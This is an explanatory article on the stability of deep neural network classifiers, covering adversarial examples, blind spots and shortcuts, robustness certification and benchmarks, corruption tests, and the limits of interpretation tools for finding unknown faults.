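# Stability of Deep Neural Network Classifiers and the Use of Interpretation Tools to Find Their Blind Spots

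## What stability and blind spots mean in a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an online comment, and assigns it one label from a fixed set. Most image and text classifiers are now deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. Such a network can perform very well on average and still fail in ways the average doesn't show. For example, an alteration too small to see may change the label, or accuracy may fall after a hospital buys a new scanner. Stability is how little a classifier's output varies under a specified kind of change. A blind spot is a region or group of inputs where the classifier does much worse than its average suggests. Interpretation tools provide some information about why a network produces its outputs, and their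 makers often recommend them for finding blind spots before the network is put into use.

### From input to label

ISO (2023), the international standards body, describes an image classifier as a mathematical function. The function takes the brightness values of the pixels, computes a probability for each possible label, and returns the most probable label. In symbols, the classifier is $f:\mathbb{R}^m\to\{1,\dots,k\}$, where $m$ is the number of pixel values and $k$ the number of labels. The probability it computes for a label is its confidence in that label. The arithmetic does not guarantee that a classifier with 95 per cent confidence is right 95 per cent of the time.

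The classifier computes its output in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using adjustable weights and passes a new list of numbers on. The list at an inner layer is the input's embedding. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) split the network at the last layer before the output. One function, $g$, turns the image into an embedding of $d$ numbers, and a second, $h$, turns the embedding into a confidence between 0 and 1. Since $h$ receives only the embedding, two images with nearly the same embedding will normally get nearly the same confidence, however different they look to a person.

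To train a network, the developer collects pairs $(x^i,y^i)$ of an input and its correct label, chooses a loss $\ell$ that is large when the network's output is far from the label, and has a computer adjust the weights $\theta$ step by step to make the total $\sum_i \ell(x^i,y^i;\theta)$ as small as it can. This total depends only on how well the outputs fit the labels. If every X-ray of an arthritic knee in the training data, and no other X-ray, carries one hospital's tag, a network that detects the tag can reach as low a loss as one that detects the arthritis. A feature like the tag, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it, is called a shortcut.

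### What a held-out test set measures

A low training loss proves little by itself. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the extreme case: a program that memorised every training example would score perfectly on them and might have to guess at anything new. Developers therefore keep back some labelled examples, the held-out test set, and count the classifier's mistakes there. With $n$ examples the test error is

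$$\epsilon_{\mathcal D}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big(f(x^{(i)})\neq y^{(i)}\big),$$

which is just the fraction of wrong labels. It estimates the population error, the fraction that the classifier would get wrong over everything the sample stands for. The standard deviation of the estimate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so about 2,500 examples bring it down to one percentage point, and about 10,000 give 95 per cent confidence that the estimate lies within one point of the truth. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not lean on a large-sample approximation, asks for roughly 15,000.

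These guarantees hold only if the test set represents the population of interest. If none of its X-rays came from a portable machine, adding a million more from fixed machines would not show how the classifier behaves on portable X-rays. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that some models have excellent test accuracy but fail catastrophically in deployment when the data suddenly change.

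The guarantees also concern an average. A classifier that is 98 per cent accurate on 10,000 images makes 200 mistakes, whether they are scattered at random or include every image of one uncommon kind. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, explain why this is worse in medicine than elsewhere. Large subsets dominate any aggregate score, and serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones. The errors that harm patients most may therefore have the least effect on the score a regulator sees.

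### Three questions about stability

ISO's 2023 standard defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. A draft companion standard, ISO (2025), requires the output to stay the same under specified perturbations. Specifying them matters because a classifier can be stable under one kind of change but not another.

In the narrowest sense, stability concerns small changes to one input. A classifier is stable around an image $x$, within a radius $\varepsilon$, if every altered image $x+r$ with $\lVert r\rVert<\varepsilon$ keeps the label of $x$. The change can also be a transformation such as rotation. In ISO's example, a picture of a car should remain "car" under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. This is a local property, so proving it for one image does not guarantee it for another. A global property would hold for all valid inputs, which requires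 a definition of "valid". Defining it is feasible for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where each input is a meaningful quantity, but much harder for raw pixels.

A second question is how the classifier performs when the inputs it receives after deployment differ from those it was built for, even though nobody has tampered with them. The ISO draft gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany and then used on Austrian speakers. In a subtler example from the draft, the intended users are half men and half women, but four-fifths of the actual users are men. Each recording in this case may be ordinary. If, for example, the system fails on 10 per cent of men's recordings and 2 per cent of women's, its overall error rises from 6 per cent to 8.4 per cent, although its behaviour on any single recording has not changed. Instability of this kind can therefore be an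 existing weakness on one group that now makes up a larger share of the inputs.

The third question is whether running the same training procedure again would give the same classifier. ISO's definitions do not cover this, because they deal only with changes to inputs. Training typically starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. A new seed gives a new network from the same data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem the name most researchers now use, underspecification, which means that the data and the procedure do not determine a single solution.

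*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a network can classify the training strings of parentheses either by checking that they nest properly or by checking only that there are as many opening as closing ones. On new strings with equal counts but faulty nesting, a network that has learned the nesting rule scores 100 per cent and one that has learned the counting rule scores 0. A test set made in the same way as the training set could not have revealed this difference. For images, *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 1,000 training runs of one small network, all with the same configuration but different seeds. With this collection, one can count how many of the runs classify each test image correctly.

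### Two meanings of "blind spot"

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used "blind spots" to mean pockets of misclassified inputs very close to ordinary, correctly classified ones. They found these pockets by using optimisation to search for the smallest alteration that would change an input's label, and called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Their examples include several ordinary photographs that a network labels "ostrich" after a change no viewer would notice. Random sampling around an image is a poor way to find such inputs. Szegedy and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that the pockets have such low probability that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet are dense enough to lie near virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number near every real number.

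Later work mostly means something else: a recognisable group of inputs on which the classifier does badly. Plumb and colleagues give the formal version. Let $D$ be a set of labelled images, $\Psi\subset D$ a coherent subset, and $p$ a measure of performance, for instance recall, the share of true cases that the classifier catches. Then $\Psi$ is a blind spot of $f$ if

$$p(f,\Psi)\ll p(f,D\setminus\Psi),$$

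that is, if performance on the subset is far below performance on the rest. "Coherent" means that one human-understandable concept unites the images, and the definition would be empty without it, since every imperfect classifier scores zero on the set of its own mistakes. The concept comes first and the measurement follows, over all the images that fit. If a classifier is right about 90 per cent of pictures of zebras with people, then gathering up the other 10 per cent would create the false impression that it fails on all of them.

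The collapsed-lung detector that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had a clear blind spot. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a chest drain visible in the image and 0.77 on those without. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the detector did worst on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal. The overall score was still fairly high because four-fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, describe a similar blind spot in a text model, which is poor at recognising toxic comments when they concern one particular demographic group.

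The two meanings call for different kinds of search. Adversarial examples rarely occur by accident, so someone has to construct them. The untreated lungs were already in the test set, but nobody had identified them as a group. Records kept with the images, such as age or scanner type, let developers define some groups, but Plumb and colleagues point out that collecting the right records requires anticipating every relevant type of error. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly argues that in medical imaging, the failures that matter to clinicians do not always match the information available to developers.

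How much the members of a group must share to count as "coherent" is less settled than the formula suggests. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped chest X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, without using the diagnosis or the network's embeddings. They found that accuracy varied clearly more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of labels. They call the low-accuracy groups blind spots, but visible or demographic differences did not readily explain them, so a radiologist might see nothing that the images in one have in common. They avoided embeddings because training pushes a network to ignore nuisances such as image noise, so the embedding may lack the irregularity that led to the error. The embedding of a degraded image of a diseased lung could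 then land among those of healthy lungs, with nothing to distinguish it.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Test scores can hide a lot, so one response is to look inside the network. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, because two models may behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle rules of thumb. They add that interpretations must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of the four common families of methods they assessed yet fully meets this standard.

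The main tools for finding blind spots in classifiers fall into four families. An attribution map scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, so a high score on the hospital tag would suggest a shortcut. A concept test measures how strongly the output depends on a property the user chooses, such as stripes, which the test often represents as a direction in the embedding. Error-grouping methods find slices, which are sets of similar inputs with high error rates, and present each slice to a person as a candidate blind spot. Synthesis methods build new inputs that drive the network towards a particular output, and a person then studies what those inputs contain. Some tools belong to more than one family. For example, *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms its slices from the concepts that a network got wrong.

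Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe a hypothetical engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis and will soon be used at a hospital. She does not know that the network relies on the hospital tag in the X-rays. Had she suspected the tag, she could have picked X-rays that carry it and checked whether the attribution map lit up there, or tested "tag" as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations can confirm reliance on a visible shortcut that the user knows about in advance, but none of the methods they tested was effective when the user did not know what to look for.

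Showing that a tool can confirm a suspected fault does not show that it can discover an unknown one. Concept tests require the user to name the concept, while attribution maps and error grouping require data in which the fault already appears. Feature synthesis needs no such data, and Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue for it on that basis in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, but a person must still recognise what the synthesised image depicts. Casper and colleagues also note that, despite all the research on interpretation, the tools have found relatively few previously unknown bugs.

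*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the negative result. It reports that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a model relies on a shortcut, even one that nobody has named in advance. But it measures what the explanations contain, and a person looking at them may still miss that information. The practical question for every tool is therefore whether it can reveal a fault that its user did not already suspect.

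This is hard to test on real networks because nobody has a full list of their faults. Experimenters therefore plant a fault, through altered images or false labels in the training data, and check whether the tool, or a person using it, finds the fault without being told. They also have to compare the tool with simpler methods. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, for example, learned about the chest drains because a radiologist looked through the detector's mistakes.

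## Stability under small changes to the input

Nobody can check that a classifier is stable around an image by trying every small alteration, because even a thumbnail has thousands of pixel values and each can go up or down. Szegedy and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 by searching for adversarial examples. Much of the later work on this kind of stability either improves their search or tries to prove that any such search would fail.

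### Searching for the smallest harmful change

Scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and choose an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$. The problem is then to find the alteration $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here $\lVert r\rVert_2$, the 2-norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the last condition keeps every pixel value within its legal range. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised

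$$c\,|r|+\mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$$

instead. The loss is small when the network gives label $l$ a high probability, so the first term favours leaving the image alone and the second favours the wrong label. They adjusted $c$ until they had a small $r$ that still changed the label. The optimiser works from the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image moves. The result is a real adversarial example, though perhaps not the nearest one.

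They tried this on AlexNet, a photograph classifier, on a car detector built on top of a network trained on YouTube images, and on several small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It worked for every network and image they tried. Two of the digit networks had error rates of about 1.6 per cent on ordinary test images. Changing the training images by an average of about 0.06 per pixel reduced both networks' accuracy on those images to zero, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors in either.

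To test whether each network has its own accidental weak points, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different designs on the first half and one on the second, then fed all three the test images they had altered to fool the first network. The table gives the error rates. Each network misclassified about 2 per cent of the unaltered test images.

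| Change to the test images | Network under attack | Other design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest alteration found (about 0.06 per pixel) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same alteration enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, few of the examples carried over to a network that had seen none of the same data. The claim that a "relatively large fraction" carries over fits the enlarged alterations better. Even so, a rate of 43 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for noise of the same size, is far too high to be a coincidence. Because examples can carry over, an attacker who cannot inspect a network can prepare them on a substitute.

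### Why random noise misses it

Searching for an alteration that changes the label is more effective than sampling random ones because images have many pixels. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each label, and the margin is the top logit minus a rival's. A small alteration $r$ changes the margin by roughly $g\cdot r$, where $g$ is the margin's gradient. An attacker who points $r$ directly opposite $g$ reduces the margin by about $\lVert g\rVert\lVert r\rVert$. A random $r$ of the same length has a typical effect smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of input values, because almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to $g$. That factor is 28 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values.

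Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise of about the same length as the smallest harmful alteration. In this linear approximation, the noise flips the label only if a standard normal variable exceeds 28, which has a probability of about 1 in $10^{172}$, so no feasible amount of testing would find a flip. Real networks are not linear, and noise affects them at lower levels than the approximation predicts. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the noise to a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times the size of the adversarial changes, roughly half of the digits were misclassified, though a person could hardly read them either.

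Random tests are still useful for estimating how often noise causes errors. If 10,000 noisy copies of an image all keep their label, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that this kind of noise causes an error less than about 0.03 per cent of the time. That may be the right figure for sensor noise in a camera, but it is almost no help in judging whether someone could find a small change that causes an error by searching for one.

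### A guarantee from the weights

A search can prove that a classifier is unstable, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it is stable. For that one needs a limit on how far the output can move. Szegedy and colleagues derived such a limit by treating the network as a chain of layers $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$. Suppose that layer $k$ has a number $L_k$ such that, for every input $x$ and alteration $r$,

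$$\lVert\phi_k(x+r)-\phi_k(x)\rVert\le L_k\lVert r\rVert .$$

If layer $k$ stretches any change in its input by a factor of at most $L_k$, then $L_k$ is called a Lipschitz bound for that layer. These bounds multiply from layer to layer, so a network with $K$ layers stretches a change in its input by a factor of at most $L=L_1L_2\cdots L_K$.

Most layers in AlexNet multiply their input by a matrix $W$, add a constant vector $b$, and replace negative numbers with zero. The constant cancels when one output is subtracted from another. Replacing negatives with zero can bring two numbers closer together but never push them apart. Hence

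$$\lVert\max(0,W(x+r)+b)-\max(0,Wx+b)\rVert\le\lVert Wr\rVert\le\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert,$$

where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the most by which it can lengthen any vector. So $L_k$ can be read off the weights, without any test images.

For AlexNet's five convolutional layers the bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. They multiply to about 793,000. To turn this into a safe radius, note that the margin is the difference of two logits. That is the logit vector multiplied by a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, which has length $\sqrt2$. The margin can therefore shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,L\lVert r\rVert$, and the label cannot change as long as

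$$\lVert r\rVert<\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a margin of 10 over every rival, the guaranteed radius is $10/(1.414\times793{,}000)$, or about 0.000009. (This leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which would contribute factors of their own.)

The alterations that fooled AlexNet averaged 0.0065 per pixel value (root mean square). Multiplying by $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx388$ converts this to a 2-norm of about 2.5, roughly 280,000 times the guaranteed radius. The bound gives no information about alterations between these two sizes.

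The bound is so loose because it assumes that each layer receives the change in the direction that layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer multiplies one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, yet together they return every input unchanged. A large product therefore doesn't show that adversarial examples exist. A small product would rule them out within a useful radius, so Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large bounds during training.

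### Estimating stability by attack

The usual measure today is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every alteration up to a size $\varepsilon$. Researchers most often measure this size with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, each value may change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

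Researchers cannot test every possible alteration, so they attack each image and count how many are still classified correctly. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any pixel that has gone too far back to the limit, and repeats. The count can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, because a weak attack may miss an alteration that would cause an error. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists one network's accuracy as 46.5 per cent on 1,000 images under 100 steps of this attack. The network's accuracy was 42.2 per cent under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test.

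AutoAttack also misses some adversarial examples. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a "best known" figure for accuracy under attack next to the AutoAttack figure, and for some defences the two differ widely. One defence, which lets only the strongest signals in each layer through, fell from 18.5 to 7.4 per cent accuracy when testers restarted the attacks many times. Another, built on stability theory for differential equations, fell from 71.3 to 64.2 per cent when testers added adversarial examples prepared on the network it was derived from. This second test used the transfer effect seen in the MNIST experiments.

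Comparing networks at a single value of $\varepsilon$ can also be misleading. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used attacks that look for the smallest successful alteration of each image, of size $d(x)$, and plotted the share of images with $d(x)>\varepsilon$ against $\varepsilon$. The curves of different networks can cross, so their ranking can depend on $\varepsilon$. When they moved $\varepsilon$ away from the leaderboard's reference value, 17 of their 20 networks for small images changed rank by at least five places under the 2-norm. They also measured how closely attacks matched the best result from their own pool of attacks. Their strongest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks it had not been tuned on under the 2-norm, and on 10 of 13 under $\ell_\infty$. The true minimum remains unknown, so even the best curve is an upper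 estimate of the share.

### Proving stability

Formal verification tries to prove that no alteration within a given limit can change the classifier's label. In its simplest form, a program starts with a range for each pixel, for example its value plus or minus 8/255, and computes the range that each number in the first layer could take. It then does the same for each later layer, up to the logits. If the lowest possible logit for the correct label is above the highest possible logit for every other label, the label is proven stable within that limit.

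These ranges grow too wide, for much the same reason as the Lipschitz bound. Suppose two neurons both copy a pixel whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the two ranges computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2. More exact methods split the problem into cases according to whether each neuron's output is zero or positive, since the network is linear within each case. With 30 neurons that could be either, there may be more than a billion cases. A verifier may therefore run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

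Developers can train a network so that the ranges stay narrow. RobustBench lists one such network, from 2020, with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its accuracy under attack was 32.64 per cent, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But its accuracy on unaltered images was only 44.73 per cent, which would be too low for most uses.

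Randomised smoothing gives a proof without analysing the layers at all. It replaces $f$ with a new classifier $g$, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the top label under the noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Moving the image by $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and if $r$ is short the old and new clouds largely overlap. So the probabilities cannot change much, however erratic $f$ is. The worst case is a boundary that is a flat plane at right angles to $r$. Then $p_A$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert r\rVert/\sigma)$ and $p_B$ rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\lVert r\rVert/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the two equal gives the radius within which the label is certain to stay the same:

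$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)$, or about 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 values, changes each value by less than half a brightness step. The radius is still about 70,000 times the one that the AlexNet bound guaranteed.

The guarantee applies to $g$, so whoever deploys the classifier must run the noisy vote on every input. They must also estimate the probabilities by sampling, which caps the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, they could claim a radius of only about 1.9 at this noise level with 99.9 per cent confidence. More noise would raise the cap but also make the images harder to classify.

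### How far robust accuracy has come

In April 2026 the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, with changes limited to 8/255, was 73.71 per cent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained the network with 300 million synthetic images added to its data. The network scored 93.68 per cent on unaltered images. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scores 94.78 per cent on unaltered images and 0.0 per cent under attack. The best result is far above the 44.04 per cent of the 2018 entry that made the modern method popular, but the newest entries date from 2024.

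The method is adversarial training. At each step the computer first attacks the training images and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered versions correctly, so training approximately solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(x^i+r,\,y^i;\theta).$$

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training by mixing adversarial examples into the training of a small network that classified digits. Its error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a network of the same size trained without adversarial examples.

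Progress is slower on harder tasks. With 100 kinds of object instead of 10, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66 per cent. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 62.12 per cent under AutoAttack at the smaller limit of 4/255, for a network that uses a technique called MeanSparse. A stronger attack lowered the same technique's score on CIFAR-10 from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent, so the ImageNet figure may also be somewhat too high.

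Most image classifiers have had no adversarial training. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) switched its large collection of image models from a weaker attack to AutoAttack, the average robustness score dropped from 0.2 to 0.04. One reason developers leave this training out is that it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were less accurate on such images by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the task. Roughly half of the comparisons used a similar design because no published figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points. A hospital with no reason to expect tampering might reasonably prefer the ordinary network.

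### A theorem about networks of fixed size

After more than a decade of work, the best classifiers still misclassify about a quarter of slightly altered CIFAR-10 images. There may be a theoretical obstacle to doing better. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* that such an obstacle exists for some problems.

Their setting is a rule that labels every point in a unit cube of two or more dimensions as 0 or 1. The developer fixes the network's design in advance: its number of layers, with $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$ neurons in the hidden ones, each of which replaces negative values with zero. The training and validation points are independent draws from one probability distribution. Choose a small probability $p$ and a number of points $q$. Bastounis and colleagues showed that there are uncountably many labelling rules and, for each rule and each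 tolerance $\varepsilon$, uncountably many distributions with the following property. If the total number of points is at least

$$C\max\big\{p^{-3},\;q^{3/2}\,[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)]^{3/2}\big\}$$

for a certain constant $C$, then with probability above $1-p$ three things are true together. Some network of the chosen design minimises the training loss and labels every training and validation point correctly. Yet for every network of that design, including this one, there is an alteration smaller than $\varepsilon$, touching at most two coordinates, that makes it wrong on at least $q$ of those points at once. And a network of a different size exists that is correct on all of the points and in a small region around each.

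A stable and accurate network exists, but no training method can produce it if the developer has settled on the first design. Adversarial training does not help, because the result covers every setting of the weights. More data does not help either, because the stable network has to grow with the data. Bastounis and colleagues trace the instability to a feature the successful network learns, which matches the labels well on the data but is itself fragile.

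It is unclear how much this explains about real classifiers. The theorem shows only that bad distributions exist, and the distribution may depend on $\varepsilon$. It does not show that photographs or X-rays follow one of them. The required amount of data is also very large. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the product term with $q=1$ is $101^3$, about a million, which is then multiplied by the constant $C$. For ten such layers it is about $10^{30}$. Networks in use have far more neurons than that, and no data set comes close to the required size. The stable network is also only guaranteed to be right near the points already drawn, which is not enough for a practical classifier. Bastounis and colleagues write that the instability problem may still be solvable, but that a solution will need a change of method, such as letting the size of the network vary. The theorem does refute the idea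 that if a stable network exists, enough data and a good enough optimiser must find it within a fixed design.

### Large changes that leave the label alone

Stability is desirable only for changes that should not affect the label. A classifier that gave every input the same label would be perfectly stable but useless. Networks also fail by keeping their label when the content of the image has plainly changed, which is called excessive invariance.

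Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, devised a search for it. It begins with a source image, such as a goose, and a target image, such as a Scottish terrier. If $\Delta x$ is the difference between the target and the current image, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss for the label "goose", the program removes the part of $\Delta x$ that lies along $g$:

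$$\Delta x_\perp=\Delta x-\frac{g\cdot\Delta x}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g .$$

The program takes a step in the remaining direction, which brings the image closer to the terrier while hardly affecting the confidence in "goose". A tiny extra step against $g$ makes up for any loss of confidence. The program then recomputes the gradient and repeats, stopping if the confidence has fallen too far. The image can change in many ways with little effect on the confidence, because with $m$ pixel values only one direction lies along the gradient and the other $m-1$ are at right angles to it.

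The search started from about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five target images for each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used design, the final images looked like their targets and differed from them by only 0.008 per pixel value on average, but the network still assigned them to the source photograph's class. Its confidence in that class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the source to the final image.

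If an image looks like a terrier, differs from a real photograph of one by about two brightness steps per value and gets the label "goose", it is also an adversarial example of the terrier. For ordinary networks, the search therefore partly rediscovers adversarial examples from the opposite direction, but it adds the straight path. When Balasubramanian and colleagues drew straight lines between ordinary adversarial examples and real images of the class they are mistaken for, the confidence dropped to nearly zero along the way. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) found a similar barrier between real and adversarial images and could usually get around it with a slightly bent path. They argue that inputs with the same prediction are connected even in untrained networks, so a connection alone may reflect the geometry of high dimensions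 more than anything the network has learned.

Adversarial training does not reliably fix excessive invariance and may make it worse. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence over triangles whose corners were a source image and two of the final images. Average confidence was 0.56 in an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 in an adversarially trained one, even though the second network was less confident about the source images. In DeiT-S, a different type of network, the average fell from 0.68 to 0.59 with adversarial training, and the final images kept visible traces of the source. Two designs are too few to show which result is typical.

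A correct proof of stability can cover changes so large that the correct label changes too. Balasubramanian and colleagues recount an example, an earlier attack on an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, which is enough to redraw parts of a digit. The attackers made changes within this limit that altered what people saw, and the classifier's agreement with people fell to 60 per cent.

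### Robust classifiers and human judgement

Robust accuracy covers only images very close to the test images, so it doesn't show how a network handles recognisable pictures further away. Reznik and colleagues tested this on four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers put in different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between those classes. Each classifier matched people's choices on the pictures made with it 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

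The near-chance scores are less damning than they look, because the average over the four classifiers had to be about 50 per cent. On every picture the two classifiers gave opposite answers to a two-way question, so exactly one of them agreed with any given person. The scores are still informative, because people largely agreed with one another and none of the four classifiers did clearly better than the rest. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, less than the 81.3 per cent of the time that people agreed with each other, though the pictures had been chosen to be difficult.

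Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer one explanation for both faults. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for instance, a cat with at least 90 per cent confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. If the region that a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it contains a vast number of images that no person would call a cat, and it also passes close to every photograph of a dog.

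The figure of 3,060 is partly due to the starting point, since random noise already varies in every direction and may need little adjustment. The geometric model, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, also explains only part of the real effect. When the ellipsoid extends in all directions, its typical squared distance from a random point drops from about 500 to about 50. This is still a distance of about 7, whereas a change within the usual limit of 8/255 has a 2-norm of at most 1.7 on these images. A comparison of 18 networks provides stronger evidence for the explanation. As it predicts, networks with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, although even the most robust had regions with far more dimensions than real photographs do.

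## Stability under changed data and repeated training

Most classifiers in use have to handle changes in their input caused by fog, a cheaper camera or a new hospital, rather than deliberate attacks. Developers want to know how often a classifier fails under such a change, either on average or in the group where it does worst. Retraining can also change which inputs a classifier fails on, even if its test score stays the same.

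### Graded corruptions

The simplest test is to damage the test images and count the errors. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They called the result ImageNet-C and asked developers not to train on it, because it is meant to measure how well a network handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

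If $C$ is a list of corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in use, the accuracy under corruption is

$$\mathbb E_{c\sim C}\big[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big].$$

Unlike robust accuracy, this is an average and not a worst case. Since nobody knows the true weights, ImageNet-C counts every corruption equally. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a network's error rates $E_{s,c}$, for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, by those of AlexNet:

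$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error is a classifier's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and given as a percentage. For ResNet-50 it was 76.7. On undamaged photographs, ResNet-50's error rate was only 55 per cent of AlexNet's (23.9 against 43.5 per cent), so it lost much of its advantage when the images were damaged.

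Newer networks keep more of their accuracy when images are corrupted. *Beyond Accuracy*, which compares 326 image classifiers, divides each network's accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images, by its accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50 keeps 51 per cent of its accuracy and classifies about 39 per cent of the corrupted images correctly. EVA02-B/14, the best all-round network in the comparison, keeps 81 per cent and classifies about 71 per cent correctly.

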